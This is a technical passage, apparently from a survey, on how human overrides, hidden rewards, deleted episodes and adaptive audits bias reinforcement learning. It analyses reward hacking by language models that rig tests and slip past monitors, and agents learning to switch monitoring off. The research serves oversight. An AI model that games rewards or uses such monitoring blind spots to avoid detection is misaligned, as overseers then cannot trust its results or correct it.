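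With more than one state, Mandal separates two kinds of stability. Let $\Delta_\pi(s,\pi')$ be the gain from acting like $\pi'$ once in state $s$ and then going back to $\pi$. For a mixture $\mu$, the largest gain from switching is

$$\text{Gap}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_s w(s)\,\Delta_\pi(s,\pi')\Big].$$

For global stability, $w(s)$ is how often the alternative $\pi'$ would visit state $s$. For local stability, it is how often the deployed policy visits $s$, so mistakes in states that policy never visits have zero weight.

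Mandal proves that local stability is always attainable. An algorithm that raises the probability of actions that would have done better so far shrinks the local gap at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, however abruptly the environment reacts. Global stability is not always attainable, and the counterexample is a chain of states that leads either to a final state that gives a reward of 1 forever or to one that gives 0. A mixture there can have a local gap of zero, but every mixture has a global gap above a fixed positive number. A robot that never goes outside can be locally stable in the same way, so a local guarantee does not rule out better options that the agent has not explored.

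To get global stability, Mandal assumes that the transitions vary across policies by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total, but allows them to change suddenly. The gap then falls to a floor of order $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. No algorithm that learns from its own trajectories can get below order $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$ in every case. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon_P = 0.01$ and constants ignored, the guaranteed floor is 9 and the unavoidable one is 0.09, while the total reward is at most 10. These bounds therefore leave open whether the remaining gap is negligible or nearly as large as the maximum reward.

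The floor doesn't depend on the rewards. If a grader changes only the grades, $\epsilon_P$ stays at zero and the floor disappears, even if the grader is erratic. If a supervisor takes over the controls and the log records the agent's intended actions, the transitions change and the floor returns.

### When only the overseer sees the reason

A hidden factor can keep Q-learning from finding $Q^*$ when it influences both which action is executed and what follows from that action. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose a supervisor overrides less when tired, and the robot can't see the tiredness. With enough exploration, Q-learning on a log of executed actions still finds $Q^*$, because tiredness doesn't change what going out leads to. But tiredness becomes a confounder if, for example, supervisors are most tired at night and carrying is also harder in the dark.

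The clearest case is a hazard that only the human can see. Each morning the robot either sorts, which earns a reward of 0.6, or carries, which earns 1 on a clear path and 0 on ice. Half the mornings are icy, and the robot can't tell which. Without a supervisor, carrying earns 0.5 on average, so the robot should sort. If a supervisor who sees the ice stops 90% of the robot's attempts to carry on icy mornings and makes it sort instead, the log will contain only 10 icy mornings of carrying for every 100 clear ones. Carrying will then appear to earn 100/110, or about 0.91, on average.

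| Icy attempts that the supervisor stops | Carrying, from a log of executed actions | Carrying, from a log of intended actions | Carrying, with no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The error grows as the supervisor becomes more reliable. The log of executed actions, which has been the safer choice so far, gives the worst estimate. Trying to carry is a good policy while the supervisor is present, since it earns 0.77 when the supervisor stops 90% of icy attempts. But a robot that has learned that carrying is worth 0.91 will keep carrying after the supervisor leaves, and then it earns 0.5.

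Confounding can also make a good action look bad. If a safety driver brakes mainly when a collision is imminent, braking will often precede collisions in the log.

### What Q-learning converges to

The assumption that fails here is that outcomes depend only on the recorded state and action. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what Q-learning does without it. The agent sees an observation $X$ instead of the true state $s$. Under a fixed behaviour policy $\pi$ that keeps trying every action, the estimates converge to the solution of

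$$Q(X,a) = \sum_s P^{\pi}(s \mid X,a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{X'}P(X' \mid s,a)\,\max_b Q(X',b)\Big].$$

The term $P^{\pi}(s \mid X,a)$ is the long-run probability that the true state is $s$ when observation $X$ and action $a$ are logged, and it depends on the behaviour policy. In the icy warehouse, the probability of ice given that the robot carries is 1/11 under supervision and 1/2 without it. Singh and colleagues conclude that no algorithm for such problems can keep Q-learning's great advantage, that its final answer doesn't depend on the policy followed during training.

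They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. In their example, two states look identical to the agent, and the action that gives a reward of $R$ in one state leads to the other, where the same action gives $-R$. With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could tell the states apart would get a total discounted reward of 10. An agent that always takes the same action gets at most −8, and one that chooses by coin toss gets 0 on average. Q-learning assumes that some fixed choice of action is best, so its greedy policy can't randomize and does worse than the coin toss.

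Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove convergence in a much more general setting that covers overseers with hidden states. They require that every observed pair keep appearing and that, for each pair, the average reward and the frequencies of the next observations converge. With a step size of one over the number of visits, Q-learning then converges to the optimal values of the decision process defined by those limits.

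The second requirement, that the overseer's habits settle down, doesn't apply when the agent sees the full state. If a careful and a careless supervisor alternate in the icy warehouse, with each shift several times longer than the one before, the estimate for carrying keeps moving between values near 0.91 and values near 0.5. It never converges, even though the probabilities for the ice and the rewards stay the same.

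Kara and Yüksel give an example in which more memory helps. A machine breaks down because of a disturbance that the agent can't see and that tends to persist. Repairs cost 1, each step with a broken machine costs 1.5, and a repair fails while the disturbance lasts. A Q-learning agent that sees only whether the machine is currently working learns to repair it whenever it is broken, at a total discounted cost of about 1.66. If the agent also sees the previous step, it learns to wait one step after a breakdown, and the cost falls to 1.59. Waiting helps because the disturbance has a 60% chance of continuing right after a breakdown, so most immediate repairs fail.

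*Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) studies agents that treat their last $N$ observations and actions as the state. The remaining loss depends on how well this window reveals the hidden state, regardless of what the agent believed before the window began. In the icy warehouse, past overrides are a useful clue. If ice has a 90% chance of lasting from one morning to the next, the value of carrying estimated from the log is 0.53 on the morning after an override. That is far above the true value of 0.10 but below the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot correctly sorts. The robot loses this clue when the supervisor is gone, which is when it needs the clue most.

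### Bounds when confounding is limited

More data of the same kind won't remove the error, because the log fits many different hidden conditions equally well. But if there is a known limit on how strongly the overseer reacts to the hidden factor, the data narrow the answer to a range.

Suppose the robot tries to carry something on half of 400 mornings. The log then contains 100 successful carries on clear mornings, 10 failures on icy ones, and 290 mornings of sorting, so the robot carried 27.5% of the time. An analyst who can't see the ice assumes that, under any hidden condition, the odds of carrying differ from the overall odds by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma = 7.2$, the probability of carrying under a given condition could be as low as 5% or as high as 73%. If the 10 failures come from conditions with the 5% probability, they represent 10/0.05 = 200 mornings. Carrying would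 then fail on half of all mornings and be worth 0.50. If they come from conditions with the 73% probability, they represent only about 14 mornings, and carrying would be worth 0.97.

The range from 0.50 to 0.97 contains the true value, but it also contains the 0.6 for sorting, so it doesn't determine what the robot should do. With $\Gamma = 2$, the same calculation gives a range of 0.84 to 0.94, which lies entirely above 0.6 and would lead to the wrong choice. The real supervisor's reaction to ice corresponds to a factor of 7.2, which can't be determined from the log.

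Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, extend this type of bound to the long-run value of a policy. They prove that their estimates approach the tightest range the assumption allows as the amount of confounded data grows. So convergence can still be guaranteed, but to a range rather than a single value, and someone who knows how the overseer works has to supply $\Gamma$.

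The supervisor can collect data that removes the need to guess $\Gamma$. If the supervisor records whether there is ice with each decision, including decisions not to intervene, the analyst can see the hidden factor and average over clear and icy mornings in their true proportions. Where a failed carry would result in nothing worse than a dropped box, the supervisor could also choose a few attempts at random, regardless of the ice, and let them proceed. The average reward on those mornings estimates the unsupervised value of 0.5 without any assumption about $\Gamma$.

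## When episodes are deleted or rewards go unseen

Throwing away every episode in which a human stepped in, and training on the rest, can fail to correct the distortion that overrides cause in what an agent learns, as a small example shows. In state $s_0$ the agent picks action $a$ or action $b$, and $b$ is worth $\gamma/2$. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$, from which the agent moves with equal probability to $s_3$, with no reward, or to $s_4$, with a reward of 2/3. Action $a$ is therefore worth $\gamma/3$, and the agent should choose $b$.

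Suppose an overseer interrupts whenever the agent reaches $s_3$, and engineers delete the whole episode. In the remaining episodes, $s_1$ always leads to $s_4$. This doubles the estimate for $a$ to $2\gamma/3$, which is more than $\gamma/2$, so the agent comes to prefer the action that leads to more interruptions.

The overseer doesn't have to step in every time. The following extension is a derivation from the same example. If the overseer interrupts in $s_3$ with probability $p$, then for every episode that reaches $s_4$, only $1-p$ episodes through $s_3$ survive. The share of surviving episodes that end in $s_4$ is $1/(2-p)$, and the estimate for $a$ becomes

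$$\frac{2\gamma/3}{2-p}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $0.44\gamma$, which is too high but still below $\gamma/2$. Once $p$ exceeds 2/3, the ranking reverses. For any $p$ below 1, the log contains infinitely many visits to $s_3$, so the exploration condition holds and the estimates converge, but to the wrong values.

### When deletion does no harm

Let $k(s,a,r,s')$ be the probability that a transition with reward $r$ and next state $s'$ stays in the log. The remaining data then follow

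$$P_{\text{kept}}(r,s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(r,s' \mid s,a)\;k(s,a,r,s')}{\sum_{r'',s''} P(r'',s'' \mid s,a)\;k(s,a,r'',s'')}.$$

Q-learning then finds the optimal values for this altered process, which matches the real one only if $k$ is the same for every outcome that can follow $s$ and $a$, so that $k$ cancels. Deletion is therefore harmless only if, for a given state and action, a transition's outcome does not affect whether it is kept. Engineers can delete more data from some states and actions than from others, as long as enough remains for each state-action pair.

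Deleting whole episodes almost always breaks this rule, because the next state affects what happens later, including whether anyone intervenes. This happens even when the overseer pays no attention to the robot. Suppose a trip is equally likely to take 10 steps and earn 1 or take 100 steps and earn 0, and the overseer interrupts for unrelated reasons with a 1% chance at each step. About 90% of the short trips finish uninterrupted but only 37% of the long ones, so deleting the interrupted trips raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.71.

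Deleting only the overridden steps is much safer. In the first example, the log would keep the step from $s_1$ to $s_3$ and lose only what happened in $s_3$. But with a single agent, there is little reason to delete even those steps, since Q-learning can use them if the log records executed actions.

### Pruning with several agents

With several agents, overriding one agent can distort what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, except when Bob's car is dangerously close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car earns more reward by tailgating, which keeps Adam from braking. Nobody overrides Bob's car, so recording its executed actions doesn't correct the distortion.

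The problem disappears if every agent learns values for the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. But ten cars with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions in every state, so designers often use independent learners, which keep values only for their own actions and treat the other agents as part of the environment.

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a matching game to prove that independent Q-learners fail. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same number. Suppose agent B prefers 0 and picks it 95% of the time. Agent A then earns 0.95 on average by playing 0. If an overseer forces B to play 1 on 90% of steps, A's average for the same action falls to 0.095, even though the overseer never overrides A.

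Their remedy is to prune, which means deleting every step on which anyone was overridden. They can't ask for convergence to an optimal policy, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do, and several learners together may never settle. Instead they require that all agents keep exploring every state and action, and that the distribution of each update, given the current estimates, state and action, not depend on the override probability. Pruning achieves this under four conditions:

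- After each step, every agent receives a signal showing whether anyone was overridden.
- Given the state and the joint action, the chance of an override does not depend on the next state or the reward.
- The update rule does not use the override probability, directly or through the data. Q-learning qualifies and ordinary Sarsa does not.
- Enough exploration survives the overrides.

The second condition is the rule for harmless deletion. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that if engineers break this rule by removing every transition into some state, the agents learn that the state is unreachable.

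Their model also assumes that each agent sees the stop signal before it chooses an action. An overseer who waits to see the choice could mislead independent learners. Suppose B would play 0 or 1 equally often, and the overseer blocks 90% of its attempts to play 1. After pruning, B appears to play 0 on 91% of steps, so A learns to cooperate with a partner that plays 0 much more often than B would.

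Pruning can also discard most of the data. If an overseer independently takes over each of ten agents on 20% of steps, only 11% of steps have no override. One of the paper's two exploration schedules also seems to contain a slip. For $m$ agents, the exploration probability and the chance of escaping an override both fall as $1/\sqrt[m]{n}$ after $n$ visits to a state. The proof multiplies the two and raises the product to the power $m$, which gives a probability of order $1/n^2$ for trying a given action. These probabilities have a finite sum, so an agent may permanently stop trying the action. Using the root of order $2m$ would repair the proof, and for a single agent it gives the square root in Orseau and Armstrong's schedule. The paper's other schedule, based on $1/\log t$, does not have this problem.

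### Reweighting what is left

When deletion does depend on the outcome, an analyst can sometimes correct for it with propensities. If run $i$ had a probability $k_i$ of staying in the log, it stands for $1/k_i$ runs like it. With $n$ runs in total, including the deleted ones, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} \frac{r_i}{k_i}.$$

A run with reward $r$ contributes $r/k$ with probability $k$ and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes $r$. This weighting removes the bias, but the variance per run is $\mathbb{E}[r^2/k] - V^2$, which grows as $k$ shrinks.

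Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 for each trip, except for the one in ten that ends in a collision, which gives −10. The true average reward is −0.1, so the robot shouldn't make these trips. The supervisor usually steps in around a collision, and engineers delete most of those runs.

| Share of collision runs kept | Average of the kept runs | Reweighted average | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
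|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.10 | −0.10 | About 1,100 |
| 10% | 0.88 | −0.10 | About 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.99 | −0.10 | About 100,000 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.90 | No number is enough |

The last row has no collision runs left to reweight, so reweighting works only if every propensity is above zero. The analyst must also know the propensities. If the engineers kept 1% of the collision runs but the analyst believes they kept 2%, each surviving collision counts for 50 instead of 100, and the estimate becomes 0.4, which makes a harmful trip look good.

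Corrections over whole episodes get worse as episodes get longer because the propensities multiply. If an overseer takes over at random on 10% of steps, an analyst who uses only episodes without overrides would keep about one 100-step episode in 38,000. Q-learning learns from one step at a time, so it can still use the 49 steps before an override at step 50.

The easiest solution is usually to flag the runs and keep them. If storage or privacy requires deletion, engineers can delete runs at random, recording each run's probability of deletion and keeping it below 1.

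### Filtering flagged runs out of language-model training

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning face the same choice when a monitor flags a run for cheating. They can drop the run or keep it and give it a low reward, and these options can push the model in opposite directions.

In a hypothetical coding task, honest attempts pass the tests 60% of the time, rigging the tests always works, and a monitor catches 90% of rigged runs. If developers drop the caught runs, every rigged run left in the data has a reward of 1, while honest runs average 0.6. Policy-gradient training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely, so it still favours rigging, though it moves towards it more slowly because fewer rigged runs remain. If developers instead keep the caught runs with a reward of 0, rigging averages 0.1 and training favours honest attempts. Zero rewards bring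 rigging's average below that of honest work once the monitor catches more than 40% of rigged runs, whereas dropping the runs doesn't do so at any catch rate below 100%.

Neither choice deals with cheating that the monitor rarely catches. If it catches 99% of crude rigging but only 10% of subtle rigging, and both are equally common at first, the remaining data contain 90 subtle cases for every crude one. Giving flagged runs a reward of 0 doesn't solve this, since subtle rigging would still earn 0.9 on average.

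Filtering makes more sense when the model imitates the remaining runs without using rewards. If 20% of runs are rigged and a filter removes 90% of the rigged ones, 2.4% of the remaining runs are rigged. The developers want this bias because they are trying to teach the behaviour of the unflagged runs. The filtered data would still be a bad basis for estimating how often the original model cheats.

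### Rewards that exist but go unseen

Often the log is complete except for the reward, because nobody was there to give it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalises this case. In its example, a household robot spills water while the owner is out. The spill has the same negative reward as when the owner is home, but the robot can't observe that reward, so the owner's silence doesn't mean the spill was fine.

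A monitored Markov decision process has two parts. The environment has states $s^e$, actions $a^e$ and rewards $r^e$, as usual. The monitor has its own states $s^m$ (the owner is home or out, say), actions $a^m$ (such as asking for feedback) and rewards $r^m$, which can represent the cost of being monitored. In place of $r^e$, the agent receives $\hat r^e$, which is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, for "unobserved". Its task is still to maximise

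$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,(r^e_t + r^m_t)\Big],$$

which includes the rewards it didn't see.

Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling $\bot$ on a three-by-three grid. The goal gives a reward of 1, penalty cells give −10, and each monitored step subtracts 0.2. In one version the agent asks for monitoring with a special action, and in another it has to press a button in a corner to switch the monitor on or off. In each version, any given method ended with the same policy on all 100 random seeds.

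| What the agent does with an unseen reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored and asks for monitoring only when it reaches the goal |
| Skips the update | Always asks for monitoring; moves at random when the monitor is off |
| Learns environment and monitor values separately and maximises their sum | Gets stuck against a wall in one corner of the button version |
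| Learns them separately and puts the environment first | Never switches the monitor off in the button version |
| Fills in the average of rewards seen earlier for that state and action | Optimal in every version |

Skipping the update is also a form of deletion. It passes the test for harmless deletion, because in this grid whether the agent sees a reward depends only on the monitor. But it fails on coverage, because the agent deletes every unmonitored step and its estimates for acting unmonitored stay at their starting values.

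The average works because the environment's reward doesn't depend on the monitor. Once the robot has seen the reward for spilling water while the owner is home, it can use that number when the owner is out. Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with such a reward table converges to an optimal policy under three conditions: the agent can reach every joint state from every other; each environment reward is visible in at least some monitor state; and the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the real reward or nothing. With endless exploration, the table approaches the true mean rewards, so the usual convergence theorem applies.

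These conditions seem to leave a gap when rewards are random, because the paper's definition lets visibility depend on the reward itself. Suppose an action pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, and a truthful monitor hides half of the zeros. The table then settles at 2/3, as it did for the supervisor who deleted half of the bad runs. A learner can't correct this unless it knows how often the monitor hides each reward. It sees a 1 half the time, a 0 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, and it would see the same if the action paid 1 three quarters of the time and the monitor hid a third of the ones. The proof must also assume that, given the state and action, visibility doesn't depend on the reward. The problem can't arise if each state and action has one fixed reward, as in the basic grids.

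In all of these tasks, the optimal policy ends with the monitor switched off, because the agent loses 0.2 reward for each step of monitoring. That is reasonable if the owner's time is the only consideration, but a designer who wants supervision to continue shouldn't penalize the agent for it.

### Finding the rewards

An agent that must be watched to learn what its actions are worth may treat being watched as a waste of reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows that this defeats a standard approach to exploration, in which the agent assumes that anything untried is excellent. In the paper's corridor example, a small coin lies near the start on the left and a large one lies far away on the right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent values both coins equally highly, so it skips the button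 to avoid the penalty and takes the nearer coin. It never sees the reward that would correct its optimism, so it keeps taking the small coin forever.

Their algorithm explores without relying on the task's rewards. At time $t$ it finds the pair of joint state and action it has tried least, and counts those tries as $N$. If $\log t / N$ is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for that pair, and otherwise it acts greedily. To reach the pair, it uses a second set of value estimates, learned by Q-learning with an artificial reward of 1 for arriving. No monitor can hide this reward.

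If the agent can reach any pair in at most $D$ expected steps, the share of time spent exploring goes to zero while the number of tries of every pair grows without limit. For a problem with 40 pairs, $D = 10$ and a threshold of 1, the expected share is at most 0.6% after a million steps, but each pair is guaranteed only about 14 tries. If a pair's reward is 1 or 0 with equal chance, an estimate of its mean from 14 observations has a standard error of 0.13.

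The experiments used grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid each non-zero reward half the time. The other four showed rewards only if the agent asked, pressed a button, found whichever expert was available, or completed a sequence of penalized actions. The new method was the only one of six to find the optimal policy in the vast majority of 100 runs for every combination of grid world and monitor. Pure optimism performed best when all rewards were visible and deterministic, but it failed when half of the non-zero rewards were hidden at random.

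### When some rewards are never visible

If a reward is never visible in any monitor state, the agent cannot discover it by exploring. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) therefore seek a minimax-optimal policy instead. The agent cannot distinguish between decision processes that differ only in rewards it can never see. The minimax-optimal policy is the best policy for the worst of these processes, in which every such reward has the lowest possible value $r_{\min}$. If the agent can eventually see every reward, this policy is the optimal policy.

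In the warehouse, suppose nobody can ever grade work done outside, and the robot's only information about that work is that its rewards lie between 0 and 1. The minimax-optimal policy assumes that carrying earns 0, so it sorts boxes forever. The robot converges to a clearly stated target, but it earns a total of 6 instead of 9, a third less. In return, it avoids the risk of spending time on carrying that turns out to earn nothing.

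Pessimism creates a problem of its own, because an agent that expects the worst from unseen rewards has no reason to go and look. Kazemipour and colleagues alternate between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent maximises reward, with bonuses for uncertainty about what it has seen and $r_{\min}$ for what it hasn't. In the others, it looks only for missing rewards. After $N$ failed attempts to see a reward, it takes the chance of seeing it next time to be at most

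$$1 - e^{-\beta/N},$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious this upper limit is. With $\beta = 5$, the limit is 39% after 10 failures and 5% after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest in looking.

With high probability, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value at all but about

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the maximum episode length, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a supervisor looks at one outcome in 20 instead of every one, the bound grows by a factor of 20. A lower bound for a simpler problem shows that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. So a reward that is almost never visible makes convergence slow, while one that is never visible changes what the agent converges to.

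Kazemipour and colleagues tested this on a grid with a treasure worth 1 and a set of cells with a penalty of 10 that the agent never sees. The agent learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor showed only 5% of rewards while switched on. Giving the agent an accurate model of the monitor in advance cut the number of steps by 30%. The earlier directed-exploration method kept entering the penalty cells because its estimates for them stayed at their random starting values. On 48 benchmarks where every reward is visible in some monitor state, the new method did better than the earlier one on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

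The hidden cells in that grid were in fact as bad as possible, so the test favored pessimism. The version in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem, because it spreads the search for rewards across training instead of doing it all at the start, and it uses settings tuned by hand for each environment.

### Guessing rewards from similar situations

A table treats every state separately, but a neural network can estimate an unseen reward from states that look similar. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tried this with a robot that waters eight plants in a ten-by-ten room. The robot's reward is 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one. The room has more than $10^{21}$ possible states, far too many for a table.

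When the robot could ask to be monitored but was penalized for asking, the two simplest methods failed again, though differently than on the small grids. A robot that counted unseen rewards as 0 always asked to be monitored, while one that skipped the steps with unseen rewards asked only when it was about to water something. A robot with a learned reward model soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.

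In another version, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. Under the table-based theory, this problem is unsolvable because the data can't rule out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still watered the plants properly on both sides, and the reward model's error was about the same in both halves.

Then the researchers put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one reduces the reward by 1. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants. The model's squared error was now two billion times as large on unseen rewards as on visible ones, partly because its error on visible rewards was almost zero. In both versions, the robot did well in the half the supervisor could see, so good results there are weak evidence of how it behaves in the other half.

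To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, then improved the robot's policy against the worst of ten models drawn at random. In a test with unfamiliar plants on the unmonitored side, a robot with an ordinary reward model watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, roughly as often as normal plants. The cautious robot watered that kind about a fifth as often and watered normal plants slightly more. The method depends on the models disagreeing about unfamiliar plants, because if they all make the same mistake, using the worst of ten doesn't reveal it.

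The supervisor could also check the other half of the room occasionally. If each action there has a 1% chance of being graded, whatever its outcome, the cacti are no longer invisible. Kazemipour and colleagues' bound would be up to 100 times larger than with constant supervision, but if the problem is small enough to represent in a table, the target would again be the true optimum. The supervisor would have to choose when to check at random, because checks prompted by earlier findings introduce their own bias.

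## When earlier findings decide what is checked next

Suppose an AI system fails at a certain kind of task half the time. An auditor who doesn't know this checks one output at random. If it is a failure, the auditor gets suspicious and checks a second one. If it is a pass, the auditor moves on. Every verdict is correct, yet the estimates are too low on average:

| First check | Second check | Probability | Estimated failure rate |
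|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | None | 1/2 | 0% |
| Failure | Pass | 1/4 | 50% |
| Failure | Failure | 1/4 | 100% |

The average estimate is 37.5% rather than 50%. If the auditor instead makes a second check only after a pass, the average is 62.5%.

Nobody deleted or misjudged anything here. The trouble is that the number of checks depends on the results, so a first pass makes up the whole estimate while a first failure makes up only half of it. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, start from an identity equivalent to

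$$\mathbb{E}[\bar X] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N, \bar X)}{\mathbb{E}[N]},$$

where $\mu$ is the true rate, $N$ the number of checks and $\bar X$ the average result. In the example the covariance is 3/16 and the expected number of checks is 3/2, which gives a bias of −1/8.

Pooling the checks can remove this bias but introduce another. If the system fails half the time on each of 100 kinds of task, the auditor makes about 150 checks and finds about 75 failures, which gives the correct rate of 50%. But if some kinds fail more often than others, the extra checks go to the worst ones. Suppose two equally common kinds fail 2% and 10% of the time, and the worse one gets 90% of the checks. The pooled rate is then 9.2%, although the system fails only 6% of the time. *CART* (2026) describes an automated search for failures in language models in which each test helps to choose the next. The search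 finds more failures than replaying a fixed list of tests, but its developers caution that the results do not estimate failure rates in real use.

### Lucky runs get corrected and unlucky runs don't

The standard model for this problem is the multi-armed bandit, a decision process with one state and several actions, called arms. Each arm gives random outcomes with a fixed mean. For an auditor, each arm is a kind of task, and the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

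Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that every arm's sample mean is, on average, at or below its true mean if the selection rule meets two conditions:

- If the rule would pick an arm with a given average, it would also pick that arm with a higher average from the same number of draws, all else being equal.
- When the rule does not pick an arm, that arm's results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

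With only two arms, the first condition is enough. The bias is zero only if the number of draws from an arm doesn't depend on that arm's results.

If an arm starts with a lucky streak, the rule keeps drawing from it, and the later draws pull its average back towards the truth. An arm that starts badly gets few further draws, so its average stays too low. For an auditor who checks more where failures have already turned up, each arm is a kind of task, and a lucky streak is a run of failures in the first few checks. This auditor therefore tends to underestimate the failure rate of every kind of task.

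The bias can be much larger for one task than for another. In a small example, task A fails 20% of the time and task B fails 10% of the time. The auditor checks each once, then gives a third check to the one with the higher observed failure rate, or to A if they tie. By Nie and colleagues' formulas, the average estimate is 19.2% for A but only 6.4% for B. B's estimate is further off because B gets the third check only if it fails and A passes.

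Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that collecting more samples after high results lowers the average estimate, while stopping on high results raises it. The bias can also have the opposite sign within a subset of the cases. Suppose an auditor tests each kind of task until its failure rate looks alarming or time runs out. On average, the estimated failure rates are too high across all kinds of task but too low among those the auditor clears, which are the ones that go into use.

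### How slowly the bias fades

Wang and colleagues work out the size of the bias for a family of rules that includes UCB1, one of the best-known bandit algorithms. In round $t$, UCB1 picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar X_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of draws from arm $a$ so far. The second term is a bonus for arms with little data.

Let $Z_a$ be the error of an arm's average, measured in standard errors. The standard error is the typical random error of an average, $\sigma_a/\sqrt{n_a}$ for outcomes with standard deviation $\sigma_a$. Without adaptivity, $Z_a$ averages zero. After $T$ rounds of UCB1,

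$$\mathbb{E}[Z_a] \approx -\frac{c\,\sigma_a}{\sqrt{2\ln T}},$$

where $c$ is 1 for an arm that is worse than the best, and $1-1/m$ for one of $m$ arms that tie for best. For a unique best arm $c$ is 0, and the bias fades much faster.

The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. With three tied arms and $\sigma = 0.99$, $Z$ averages −0.18 after 1,000 rounds and −0.09 after a trillion. Measured in standard errors, the sample mean's downward bias is about twice as large, because $Z$ gives less weight to the unlucky runs with few draws. Pass/fail outcomes have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so their bias is at most about half as large.

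The bias hardly matters for an arm that is clearly worse than the best. UCB1 draws from such an arm only on the order of $\ln T$ times, so its standard error is large, and the bias is only about the square of the standard error. An arm tied for best gets a fixed share of the rounds. After a million draws its estimate looks very precise, but the bias is still comparable to the standard error, up to a logarithmic factor. Ties are plausible in an audit, since a system may well fail about equally often at several kinds of task. Wang and colleagues conjecture that near-ties behave similarly.

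The bias matters most for one-sided questions, such as whether a failure rate is below a legal limit. With three tied arms, 1,000 rounds and normally distributed outcomes, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 6.8%, and one with a nominal rate of 1% has an actual rate of about 1.5%. An auditor who searches for failures and then runs this test will too often certify a system that only just meets the limit as safer than it is. A test of whether the failure rate is above the limit errs in the opposite direction, so the errors largely cancel in two-sided tests and ordinary confidence intervals.

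More exploration reduces the bias, but the auditor finds fewer failures. Regret is the number of additional failures that the auditor would have found by always checking the worst kind of task. If a larger function $f_t$ replaces $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ in the bonus, the standardised bias shrinks as $1/f_T$ while regret grows as $f_T^2$. The bias multiplied by the square root of the regret therefore approaches a constant, so halving the bias quadruples the regret.

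### What survives adaptivity

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. In *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) prove that an arm's sample mean is consistent if the number of draws from that arm goes to infinity, however the analyst chose them. The asymptotic theorem for Q-learning likewise holds however the agent picks its actions, as long as it keeps visiting every state-action pair indefinitely.

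The average estimate can stay wrong even if the expected number of checks grows without limit. Suppose the auditor drops a kind of task for good if it passes its first check, and otherwise keeps checking it forever. If the true failure rate is 50%, half of all such audits end with an estimate of 0%, and in the other half the estimate approaches 50%. The average estimate approaches 25%, which is further from the true rate than the 37.5% from two checks.

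Ordinary confidence intervals are more fragile, because they assume errors follow a normal curve of predictable width. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two identical arms. Each arm gets 50% of the draws in the first half of the experiment, and whichever arm is ahead gets 90% in the second half.

The arm that is ahead at half-time ends up with 70% of all draws, so its lucky first half makes up 36% of its final average. The arm that is behind gets the other 30%, so its unlucky first half makes up 83%. The resulting bias is about a fifth of a standard error, however long the experiment runs.

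Basic propensity reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is much noisier in some runs than in others, depending on chance. This happens because each draw in the second half gets a weight of 10 if it comes from the arm that is behind, but only 1.1 if it comes from the leader.

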